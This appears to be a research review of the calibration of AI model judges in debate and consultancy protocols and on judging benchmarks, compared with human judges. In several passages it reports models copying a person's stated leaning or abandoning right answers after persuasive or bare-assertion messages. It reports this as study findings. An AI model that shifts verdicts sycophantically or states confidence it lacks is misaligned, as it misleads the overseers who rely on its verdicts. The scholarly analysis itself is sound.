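The judge seems overconfident in high-confidence verdicts and underconfident in low-confidence ones. In every verdict given at 100% confidence, the error happened to be upward, so these verdicts must be right less often than stated. If we instead group the verdicts by their real chance of being right, the average confidence in each group exactly matches that chance.

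Random error can also produce the hard–easy effect. If the evidence leaves a question at 50–50 but the judge's impression is off by 20 points in a random direction, the judge will pick whichever answer the error favours and report 70% confidence, but will be right half the time. If the evidence is conclusive, an error can only lower the judge's confidence. The same unbiased noise therefore makes a judge overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

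Random error plausibly explains part of the result for human debates in the 2023 study, where judges were overconfident above 90% and underconfident below. It explains human consultancy less well, because judges there were overconfident below 90% too. It can't explain why the COVID-19 judges sided with consultants in 73% of all sessions when only about half of the consultants were right, since random error would push judges away from the consultant as often as toward them.

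Pooling several people's probabilities worked well in the 2024 study. It removes much of their random error but leaves any bias they share.

### Strength and weight of evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) argue that people base their confidence on the **strength** of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and take too little account of its **weight**, meaning how reliable it is. This explanation fits the difference between debate and consultancy.

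One of their experiments used a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without revealing which side. If heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side, the odds that it is heads are

odds = (0.6/0.4)^(heads − tails)

The probability that the coin favours heads depends only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. That difference is 5 for both 5 heads in 5 spins and 19 heads in 33 spins, so the probability is 88% in both cases. But 5 out of 5 looks far more impressive than 19 out of 33. People were overconfident when a small sample gave an extreme result and underconfident when a large sample gave a moderate one.

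Griffin and Tversky also give the example of a letter of recommendation, where the warmth of the letter is the strength of the evidence and the credibility of the writer is its weight. A consultant's argument is like a glowing letter from someone who had to write one. It may be fluent and full of quotations, but the researchers assigned the answer at random, and the consultant would have argued for the other answer if assigned it. A judge who responds to the quality of the argument and forgets that the answer was assigned will be overconfident.

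In debate, the opponent makes each case look less one-sided, but the evidence from both sides together is more reliable. If judges respond mainly to how one-sided the arguments look, they will be less confident than they should be. This fits the finding that human debate judges are underconfident when their stated confidence is below 90%. It remains a conjecture, because none of the debate studies varied the strength of the evidence (how one-sided it looks) separately from its weight (how reliable it is).

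More direct evidence comes from Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996), in which people read arguments from legal disputes and predicted how a jury would vote. Some read both sides' arguments and others read only one side's. Those who read one side were less accurate but more confident, even though they knew the other side's arguments were missing. Asking them to consider how strong the missing case might be reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

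## Do messages from an interactive judge change calibration?

In the 2024 study, GPT-4-Turbo was better calibrated when judging interactive debates than static ones, though it was still overconfident. Its calibration was nearly the same for interactive and static consultancy.

When GPT-4-Turbo judged the interactive sessions, it read the messages a person had written to the experts and wrote none of its own. Khan and colleagues thought that reading these messages probably explained the improvement in debate, but they did not test this.

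They had a similar problem elsewhere in the study. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 debates between human experts, collected by Michael and colleagues. They deleted the human judge's last message from each debate because judges had often written something like "I'm leaning towards A", which could have taught the model to take the answer from that message. When they put example debates into a judge's prompt, they deleted all of the judge's messages.

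It is unclear how often human judges revealed a leaning in the 2024 debates. In the 2023 sessions, the judge could end the debate at any point, so the last message might come just before the verdict. In 2024, judges could write only after each of the first two rounds, so a judge who voiced a leaning could still change sides after the final arguments.

### Copying a person's answer

Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in every verdict. On static debates it is right 76% of the time, so it is overconfident by 19 points. On interactive debates it adopts the answer that the human judge seems to favour and is right 88% of the time, so it is overconfident by only 7 points. But its confidence is still the same for right and wrong verdicts, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases and no confidence threshold can separate the verdicts that need checking.

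That improvement would have little practical value, because a capable person who has already judged the debate can supply a verdict directly, and a model judging alone, as it would during training, has no human leaning to copy.

The same reasoning predicts an even larger change in consultancy:

| Protocol | Model's accuracy alone | Gap at 95% confidence | Accuracy if it copies the person | Gap at 95% confidence |
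|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 76% | 19 points | 88% | 7 points |
| Consultancy | 54% | 41 points | 78% | 17 points |

If GPT-4-Turbo were simply adopting the person's answer in both protocols, the gap should shrink by 24 points in consultancy, twice as much as in debate. The exact numbers are only illustrative, because GPT-4-Turbo's accuracies come from the prompt that let it reason first. Khan and colleagues saw little difference between the two forms of consultancy, so GPT-4-Turbo cannot have been simply adopting the person's answer in both protocols.

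It might still have copied some of the time. If the model's confidence stays fixed, the gap shrinks by

f × (r − a)

where f is the share of transcripts in which the model copies a leaning, r is how often those leanings are right, and a is how often the model would have been right without them. If f is one half and the other numbers are as in the table, the gap shrinks by 6 points in debate and 12 in consultancy.

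With about 238 transcripts in each arm, two arms could differ by chance by up to about 8 points in debate and 9 in consultancy, even if the verdicts were independent. A 24-point change in consultancy would have been obvious, and a 12-point change would probably have been visible. If the model copied a leaning in only a quarter of transcripts, the changes would be 3 points in debate and 6 in consultancy, and both could be too small to distinguish from chance. But copying at that rate could not explain much of an improvement in debate that was large enough to see on a plot.

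### Why debate might improve and consultancy not

The leanings may have been less useful in consultancy. After two rounds with one persuasive consultant, many people will lean towards the consultant's answer, which is wrong half the time. If they do so in 95% of cases when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, their leanings are right only 55% of the time. A model with 54% accuracy gains almost nothing by copying them. People may also have revealed their leanings less often in consultancy, since a judge can ask a consultant for contrary evidence without saying which answer looks better.

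Another explanation does not depend on leanings. Reading a sceptical question may make the model less sure of what the experts say. Interactive debate adds questions to a format that had none, whereas interactive consultancy replaces questions written by GPT-4-Turbo with a person's. The model's confidence should therefore fall when questions are added to debate but change little in consultancy. If average confidence fell from 95% to 88% and accuracy stayed at 76%, the gap between them would shrink from 19 points to 12.

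Another result from Khan and colleagues gives this idea some support. In consultancies of up to six rounds, model judges became more accurate as the rounds went on, and consultants became less persuasive whether they argued for the right or the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that repeated questions make the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. However, more rounds also mean more text from the consultant, and a weak case may become less convincing as the judge reads more of it.

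People were no more accurate in interactive debates than in static ones, which suggests that the questions did not draw out better evidence. But the experts' answers may have spelled out something that people had already inferred and the model had missed.

Finally, the experts wrote new arguments for every session, so the interactive debates may have contained clearer arguments by chance. The model may also have reached more correct verdicts by luck. All four arms used the same 47 questions, which removes some of this variation but not the differences between transcripts.

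The idea that questions lower confidence explains the consultancy result with the fewest extra assumptions. Partial copying is also plausible, particularly if people's leanings were poor in consultancy. Copying a good leaning should mainly raise accuracy, while doubt should mainly lower confidence. The published curves don't show which of these changes narrowed the gap in debate, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

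### Interaction and accuracy

Khan and colleagues were surprised that human judges gained nothing from interaction, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The expert with the right answer failed to address the judge's question in only 5% of the failed debates, or about three, so experts ignoring questions was not the main problem.

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the judge's messages during debates on 400 questions, then gave the transcripts to several model judges. Every judge was less accurate on these interactive debates than on static ones. Most of the judges were reading another model's messages, so the result concerns reading such messages at least as much as writing them. The extra text may have contributed, because weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo also lost accuracy when debates went beyond two rounds.

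In 2026, Elasky and colleagues let the judge ask questions in preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B. They found no significant effect on accuracy and left the questions out of their main experiments. Their task was different because the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, which left less for questions to uncover. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people's confidence changed over the session, but judges could question the experts in every debate, so there are no debates without questions for comparison.

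Messages could still affect calibration, because a message can change a judge's confidence without changing its verdict. Neither the 400-question test nor the Qwen test reported confidence.

### What messages do to a model's confidence

A message with no new information can change a model's confidence. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models guess a city or an object from clues given one at a time. They sometimes replaced the latest clue with a placebo, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its guess being true. In the city game, the placebo raised Qwen2.5-72B's confidence from 52% to 67% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 74% to 85%. Llama-3.1-70B's did not change, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 4 points. In the object game, confidence fell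 by an average of 4 points after the placebo.

These shifts are large enough to matter for the debate result, but they don't reliably go in the direction needed to explain it. The layout of the text also affected confidence. Condensing the clues into a summary hardly changed accuracy, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's confidence in the city game from 81% to 52%. Deleting a judge's messages from a transcript could therefore change confidence just by making the text look less like a conversation.

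Messages that argue for an answer can make calibration much worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions and then sent it a message meant to change its answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.10 to 0.20 on three sets of questions, including a rise from 0.06 to 0.26 on one of them. The model became more overconfident because it often abandoned right answers without a matching drop in confidence. In 23.7% of the cases where its confidence rose after the message, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Gemma-2-9B's ECE rose less, from 0.10 to 0.15, on the set where Llama's rose most.

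This is the opposite of what happened with the interactive debates. Copying could explain both results, because a model that copies others' opinions gains accuracy when those opinions are usually right and loses it when they are meant to mislead. But the settings differed. Llama was answering from memory and had already committed to an answer, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was reading an exchange between other parties.

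*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how eight models responded to a counterargument to their own answer. The counterargument came either as a user's reply in conversation or side by side with the original answer, in which case the model had to choose between them. On average, the models adopted the counterargument 56% of the time in conversation and 44% side by side. Llama-3.3-70B showed one of the largest differences, 86% against 57%, and GPT-4o-mini was the only model to adopt the counterargument more often side by side.

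When the user gave no reasons and wrote only that the answer should be a particular letter, the models still switched 84.5% of the time on average, and 76% of the time when their original answer had been right. These figures probably overstate how often GPT-4-Turbo would copy a leaning from a transcript, because a judge that reads a finished debate is closer to the side-by-side condition. Kim and Khashabi measured which answers the models chose, not their confidence.

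Carro and colleagues instructed each model judge to start with either a true or a false general belief about the topic of a debate. After the debate, panels of three or seven judges exchanged their views and then gave individual verdicts. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority.

Minority judges were not consistently more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. In panels of seven copies of the same model, they gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. The instruction to hold a false belief may have made some judges unusually stubborn, and a majority of other judges influences a model more than one person's remark does. Still, models evidently change their verdicts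 after reading other judges' verdicts, even when those are wrong.

A message can also make a judge's verdicts less stable without leading it to favor a particular answer. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two chatbot replies and then asked them to reconsider. None of 200 verdicts changed after a neutral request. When a message argued for the reply the judge had rejected, 49% changed, and 74% did when the message cited disagreement from outside experts.

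The researchers then chose which reply the message would favour independently of the judge's verdict, so it sometimes supported the judge's existing choice. In this setup, 19% of verdicts changed, but the judges chose the named reply no more often than after a neutral request, so about as many changes must have gone away from it as towards it. The judges seem to have reacted mainly to being challenged, which weakens the assumption that a model will adopt whatever preference it reads.

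The judges' confidence fell less than their agreement with human preferences. In the version that always opposed the judge's choice, average stated confidence fell from 89% to about 82% after the appeal to experts, while agreement fell from 67% to 48%. If agreement is treated as a measure of accuracy, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 22 points to 34.

### Reading messages and writing them

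A judge that writes its own messages can see them when it decides. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of seeing an earlier answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, recorded its confidence, and then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

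When the answer was hidden and there was no new information, the model's second confidence was, on average, almost the same as its first. Showing the answer, still with no new information, raised its confidence by 21 points. Across all versions of the test, the model also changed its answer less often when the answer was shown, in 13% of cases instead of 33%.

The second prompt could also report the answer of another model with a stated accuracy. If Gemma was 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, its confidence should have fallen to

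(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

That is a drop of 17 points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as this rule requires, which would lower its confidence in the example to about 37%. It gave supporting advice close to the right weight.

So a judge may give too much weight to a stranger's disagreement and also become too sure of an answer because it has already written it down. If a model writes "I'm leaning towards A" after the first round, that sentence alone could make it more confident in A by the third. Reading a person's messages might then improve the model's calibration, and writing its own might worsen it. This is conjecture, since Gemma was answering geography questions and not judging debates, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2024 result as evidence that a model should question the experts itself.

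### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would take interactive debates that people have already judged and give a model several versions of each transcript. The experts' arguments would be the same in every version, so differences in the results could not come from better evidence or an easier debate.

The first version is intact. The second removes the judge's messages but keeps the experts' replies, including any evidence the questions drew out. The third rewords each message as a neutral request, so "I'm leaning towards A, but can B explain the letter?" becomes "Please explain the letter." The fourth adds a sentence to the neutral version in which the judge leans towards the wrong answer.

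If the transcripts contained only false leanings and accuracy fell, it would not be clear whether the model had copied the leaning or just become less certain overall, as GPT-4o apparently did. Adding a leaning towards the right answer in an equal number of transcripts would distinguish the two explanations, because copying would raise accuracy there and a general loss of certainty would not.

For the fifth version, the model has to question the experts itself in new sessions. The researchers would also run new static debates on the same questions and compare the two. The explanations predict different results:

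| Version | If the model copies leanings | If questions make it less sure | If questions draw out evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages removed | Accuracy falls and the gap widens | Confidence rises and the gap widens | Little change |
| Neutral rewording | Accuracy falls and the gap widens | Little change | Little change |
| False leaning added | More confident errors for the answer it names | Little change beyond the neutral version | Little change |
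| Model asks its own questions | No gain over static debate | Lower confidence than in static debate | Better accuracy if its questions are good |

Except where noted, the first three rows compare each version with the intact transcript. If chance produced the 2024 result, new intact transcripts should show no advantage over new static debates. More than one explanation could be partly right. Removing messages might both lower accuracy and raise confidence, so the researchers should report each measure as well as the gap.

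The results should also include AUROC, because copying a person's leaning can make the model less overconfident without helping to identify its errors, as in the 95% example. But if people write "I'm fairly sure it's A" in some debates and "I have no idea" in others, the model could copy their certainty as well as their answer. Its confidence would then better separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, raising AUROC, and that improvement should disappear when the messages are reworded neutrally.

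Removing messages also changes the layout, and changes in layout shifted confidence in the guessing games. An extra version could replace each message with a placebo such as "I have read this round." If the placebo has the same effect as a real question, the effect does not depend on the question's content.

The fifth version needs another control. A language model retains nothing between calls except the text it receives, so it has "written" a message only in the sense that the message appears as its own earlier turn. The researchers could give the finished session to another copy of the model, with the same messages labelled as a stranger's. Any difference between the two copies would then come from the label. Kumaran and colleagues' result suggests that the copy that sees the messages as its own will be more confident, especially if they reveal a leaning.

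Researchers should run the same tests on consultancy, where the original explanation was weakest. They could reword GPT-4-Turbo's questions and a person's questions in the same neutral style. If the model is equally overconfident with both sets, but less overconfident than it is without questions, then having questions reduces overconfidence regardless of who wrote them.

Using the same transcripts in each version reduces the number needed. Detecting a 6-point change in accuracy with 80% power takes about 720 transcripts per group if each group has different transcripts. If both versions use the same transcripts, and the verdict is right in only one version for 20% of them, about 430 are enough. That is still nearly twice the number of interactive debates in the 2024 test, and the debates should cover many more than 47 questions.

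An easier first step would be to label which existing messages voice a leaning and check whether the model is better calibrated only where a person voiced one. But people probably voice a leaning more often when the debate is clear, and clear debates are also easier for the model.

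## Are newer model judges still overconfident?

Most newer judges that researchers have tested are still overconfident, although the best were off by only about 10 points on hard questions in 2025. There is less evidence for models released in 2026, and much of it comes from models rating their own answers. No one seems to have repeated Khan and colleagues' comparison, in which people and a model read the same debate and consultancy transcripts. Newer models have judged debates since then, but no one appears to have published their calibration curves alongside those of people.

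### Fourteen judges on hard pairs

In August 2025, Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error, so the right verdict doesn't depend on taste. They measured each model's confidence in up to three ways: stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled verdicts, and token probabilities. The table shows results for nine of the judges.

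| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 12 points | 13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 | 67 | 66 |
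| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

The more accurate judges look much better calibrated, but mostly because they were right more often. A judge's average confidence can't be higher than its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the judge is overconfident at every level. For stated confidence, the sum is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 judges, while their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. The sum for the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is 70%. So Mistral-Nemo was probably about as sure of its verdicts as DeepSeek-R1, though it was right only about a quarter as often.

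Claude Sonnet 4's calibration depended heavily on how its confidence was measured. Its accuracy was 64% with both methods, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 18 points when it stated its confidence as a number and 35 points when confidence was calculated from ten sampled verdicts. The sampled verdicts were nearly always the same, including when they were wrong.

GPT-4.1's stated confidence was too high but still useful. Tian and colleagues report accuracy for verdicts within 10 and within 15 points of complete certainty, from which one can work out three groups:

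| GPT-4.1's stated confidence | Verdicts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of certainty | 133 | 111 (83%) |
| Between 10 and 15 points from certainty | 127 | 69 (54%) |
| Lower | 90 | 41 (46%) |

Keeping only the first group would raise accuracy from 63% to 83% but keep only 38% of the verdicts. A user who accepted every verdict with a confidence of 85% or higher would get 69% accuracy, because the second group was right barely more than half the time. On this test, accuracy differed between 85% and 95% confidence by much more than ten points, and a user could learn that only by checking GPT-4.1's verdicts against an answer key.

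### How ECE can exceed 50 points

A judge that guesses between two answers and always reports 100% confidence is overconfident by 50 points, so its ECE is 50 points. A judge can only have a higher ECE if it does worse than guessing on at least some of its verdicts. In Tian and colleagues' results, all nine ECE values above 50 points come from judges that are less than 50% accurate. Mistral-Nemo, for example, is 20.3% accurate, and its stated confidence is consistent with an average of 94.5%, a gap of 74.2 points.

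The arithmetic is sound, but the accuracy is oddly low. Random guessing on 350 pairs would give about 175 correct answers, give or take 9, and Mistral-Nemo got 71. If these were plain choices between two answers, reversing every verdict would give 80% accuracy, higher than any of the 14 judges achieved while stating confidence. A small model seems unlikely to recognise the correct answers that well and then reliably choose the others.

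Tian and colleagues do not explain the low accuracy. They may have counted replies in the wrong format as errors, or counted a verdict as right only if the judge gave it in both answer orders. Under the second rule, a judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. If the judge that always picked the first answer reported 95% confidence, it would be overconfident by 95 points under this rule, but by 45 points if each verdict were scored separately, because half of its verdicts would be right.

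This is conjecture, but it is a reason to treat the most extreme values with caution. GPT-4o's 50% accuracy is less puzzling because guessing would give the same result. If its verdicts were plain choices, it was guessing on these pairs while reporting around 90% confidence, much as GPT-4-Turbo did in consultancy.

### Judges measured in 2026

The swapped-order problem also appears in newer tests. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models including Gemma and Llama chose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Swapping the passages reversed between 24% and 45% of the choices, depending on the model. In around 75% of those reversals, the model's confidence was above 95% in both orders.

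This is the same kind of error as GPT-4-Turbo's in 2024, but here it is clear what the percentage refers to. Between 18% and 34% of all pairs received two contradictory verdicts, each with more than 95% confidence. These pairs alone add at least 8 to 15 points to the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Confidence was no better at separating right judgments from wrong ones in the pairs where the order made no difference. On one of the two test sets, Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% when it was right and 96.4% when it was wrong. Averaging the two orders helps with the reversals. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) found that a confidence computed from this average was better calibrated than the usual measures on several sets of pairs.

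The overconfidence in Landesberg's test of 490 pairs was less uniform. When the judge stated a probability between 80% and 100% that reply A was better, the average was 88% and A won 76% of the time. The gap was wider between 60% and 80%, where the average was 69% and A won only 46% of the time. But when the judge gave A less than 20%, it was slightly underconfident: its average for B was 83%, and B won 88% of the time. Token probabilities were worse. In the lowest range for A, they averaged 97% for B, but B won 69% of the time.

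Afrin and Shihab had eight small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, read a question and a single answer and state the probability that the answer was correct. The answers came from another small model and covered eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to code. Before any correction, the judges' average Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

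A score that high proves overconfidence, because a judge whose confidence never exceeds its accuracy can't score worse than 0.25 on a yes-or-no question. By Murphy's decomposition, at least 0.164 of the score must come from miscalibration, which means a root-mean-square gap of at least 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Two of the eight tasks marked most answers right or wrong by their word overlap with a reference text, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts.

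These studies show that overconfident judges were still common in 2026. They provide little evidence about the strongest models, because researchers often use small open models, which are cheap to test.

### Models rating their own answers

The strongest models' overconfidence has been measured better when they rate their own answers to questions than when they act as judges. The tasks differ because a judge sees two finished answers, often with arguments for them, while a model rating its own answer has just produced it and may repeat whatever misunderstanding led to it. The results still help show whether a model's stated percentages can be trusted.

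ffrench-Constant and colleagues published *Confidence Bench* in July 2026, with 50 questions in each of four categories. Some need mental pictures of moving objects and some need precise arithmetic. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a Harry Potter chapter. The last category is practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

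Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, practically tied with the one human tester's 0.105. The tester had internet access but only one minute per question.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so not all language models are overconfident. Calibration also doesn't always improve with newer releases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, scored worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models and had the worst score of all 15 models, at 0.367 (lower is better). Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, with scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

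*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six companies' leading models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. A question might ask what an investment mandate allowed on a certain date, which required finding the version in force at the time. The models received only the documents needed for the answer in the "clean" condition and the whole folder in the "buried" condition. Each model answered every question three times in each condition and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

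When the folder was clean, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. When the evidence was buried, its answers in that range averaged 98.4% confidence and 81% accuracy. In the same range, Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when the folder was clean, with 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy, but was overconfident by about 5 points when the evidence was buried.

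However, counting only answers given with at least 90% confidence makes some models look less overconfident than they are. Fable 5, for example, gave 20 clean answers a confidence in the eighties, and only 13 were right. The next table therefore includes every answer that came with a confidence, and adds an easier quiz in which five of the models read values off charts. Each number is average confidence minus accuracy, calculated from Sánchez's figures.

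| Model | Chart quiz | Documents, clean | Documents, buried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | +1 point | +16 | +19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +14 | +15 | +21 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | −2 | +13 | +21 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | −6 | +5 | +11 |
| Fable 5 | −8 | +2 | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 | not tested | +2 | +8 |

This looks like the hard–easy effect in people. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 98% in all three columns, while its accuracy fell from 97% to 83% and then to 79%. Fable 5's confidence stayed around 90%, so it was underconfident on the quiz and overconfident when the evidence was hard to find. No single column is enough to judge its calibration, including the middle one, where it looked well calibrated.

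The document gaps are probably somewhat too large because the automatic grader rejected some right answers, such as "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3 points averaged over all the answers, and a looser regrading changed more. The gaps of 2 points could easily be zero, particularly with only 41 different questions. The gaps of 13 to 21 points are harder to attribute to grading errors or the small number of questions, and Sánchez found a substantial number of confident mistakes under every grading method.

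### When the right verdict is somebody's preference

Many model judges work on questions that have no answer key, such as which of two replies is better written. Their answers are then compared with people's preferences, and people disagree with one another.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, an especially contested kind of judgment. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer.

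Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, although both are at the frontier on general agent benchmarks. With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

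Models gave each proposal a probability of winning, but Baig and colleagues converted the probabilities into choices of a winner and scored those, so their results measure accuracy, not overconfidence. They also report that swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's probabilities by as much as 25 points.

Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers' preferences agreed just 53% of the time, so the 77% doesn't measure how well researchers judge proposals in general. When researchers felt strongly confident, agreement was 59% before the discussion and 68% after it, so colleagues often disagreed even with experts who felt very sure. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance, since people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might well change both sides' results.

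Disagreement matters for calibration because it can make the same judge look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how researchers build the reference. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A in each of many pairs, and a judge picks A every time with 90% confidence:

| Reference | How often A is "right" | Judge's gap |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | 60% | +30 points |
| Majority of three people | 65% | +25 |
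| Majority of five people | 68% | +22 |
| Majority of everyone | 100% | −10 |

The judge's verdicts and confidences are identical in all four rows. Its confidence should be 60% if it is predicting what a randomly chosen person would prefer, but it could safely be 100% if it is predicting what most people prefer. When the prompt is only "Which reply is better?", it is unclear which of these the judge should predict. On *TASTE*, a judge that always reported 95% would probably be overconfident even if it judged as well as the researchers did. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so a model could do better by learning that person's taste.

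Pooling people's ratings can also distort comparisons between models and people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) examined this with ratings of code summaries, messages describing code changes, and the readability of code. The raters often disagreed. When six people rated how well a message described a change, they all gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages.

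Researchers often measure how well a model judge agrees with the median of several people's ratings, then compare that with how well the people agree with one another. This favours the judge, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. He et al. instead compared each person with the median of the others. By this measure, all three judges that earlier studies had found best scored below the human level overall.

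A model judge could still appear to do better than people on the most disputed items, partly because of how researchers pick those items. They count an item as disputed when the human raters disagree on it, so those raters are guaranteed to agree poorly, while the judge's rating plays no part in the selection. To test this, He and colleagues gave a person the judge's role and kept that person's ratings out of the selection. For the content of code summaries, the person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo.

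The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently closer to people's ratings than the older judges. The study by He and colleagues measured agreement, not confidence, but any comparison of people's and models' calibration on preferences has the same problem. If a person's own vote is part of the reference, that person will look more accurate, and so less overconfident, than a model with the same opinions.

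### Judges in late 2026

The table lists the main results, with positive numbers meaning overconfidence. In the last four rows, the models rated their own answers, which is not judging in the strict sense.

| Task | Reference | Model | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct answer of two (Tian and colleagues) | Objective answer | GPT-4o | Stated; ten samples; token probability | ECE 39; 47; 45 points |
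| The same | Objective answer | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Stated; ten samples; token probability | ECE 12; 7; 7 |
| Choose the better reply (Landesberg) | Which reply won | One judge, 490 pairs | Stated; token probability | Average error 12; 27 |
| Choose the more relevant passage (*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*) | Relevance labels | Gemma | One value for each order | 98% confident when right, 96% when wrong |
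| Say whether an answer is correct (Afrin and Shihab) | Mostly automatic checks | Eight small open models | Stated | At least 40 (root mean square) |
| Choose the better proposal (Baig and colleagues) | One researcher's preference | Fable 5 | Probability turned into a choice | Accuracy only, 60% |
| Own answers, four options (ffrench-Constant and colleagues) | Objective answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | Stated | Underconfident in every category |
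| The same | Objective answer | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Stated | Overconfident overall, Brier score 0.367 |
| Own answers, financial documents (Sánchez) | Answer key | GPT-5.6-sol | Stated | +16 clean, +19 buried |
| The same | Answer key | Fable 5 | Stated | +2 clean, +8 buried |

Some of these gaps are ECEs and others are averages that let errors cancel, and the questions differ in difficulty. The gaps therefore can't show that one company's judges are better calibrated than another's, or that calibration has improved steadily over time.

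In late 2026, it is still reasonable to expect some overconfidence from a model judge on hard questions until a test on similar questions shows otherwise. The amount is much less certain. GPT-4o's measured overconfidence of 40 points or more is a poor guide to a strong reasoning model, as is DeepSeek-R1's 7 to 12 points to a small model. Good calibration on an easy test is only weak evidence of good calibration on harder questions, since GPT-5.6-sol's confidence barely changed when its questions became harder.

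Studies since 2024 have added little support for the claim that people are better calibrated than model judges on the same evidence. The claim still depends mainly on a comparison between GPT-4-Turbo and a filtered group of annotators reading arguments about short stories. The newer studies have no human judges, have only one, or compare accuracy and agreement but not confidence.

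## Why are model judges overconfident?

Researchers have proposed several causes of overconfidence, but they have tested most of them on models that answer questions. A judge chooses between answers that other models wrote, so a cause that makes a model too sure of its own answers may have little effect on a judge.

### Training on human preferences

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is trained in a way that rewards calibration. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and this is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gives 70% to one of two answers in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average log₂ score is −1.00, and lowering the probability to 60% would raise the score to −0.97. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that training is likely to make such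 an easy improvement.

In preference training, by contrast, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. Suppose answer A earns a reward 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that picks A 60% of the time earns a reward in 52% of cases, while one that always picks A earns one in 60%. Training therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, although A is no more likely to be right than before.

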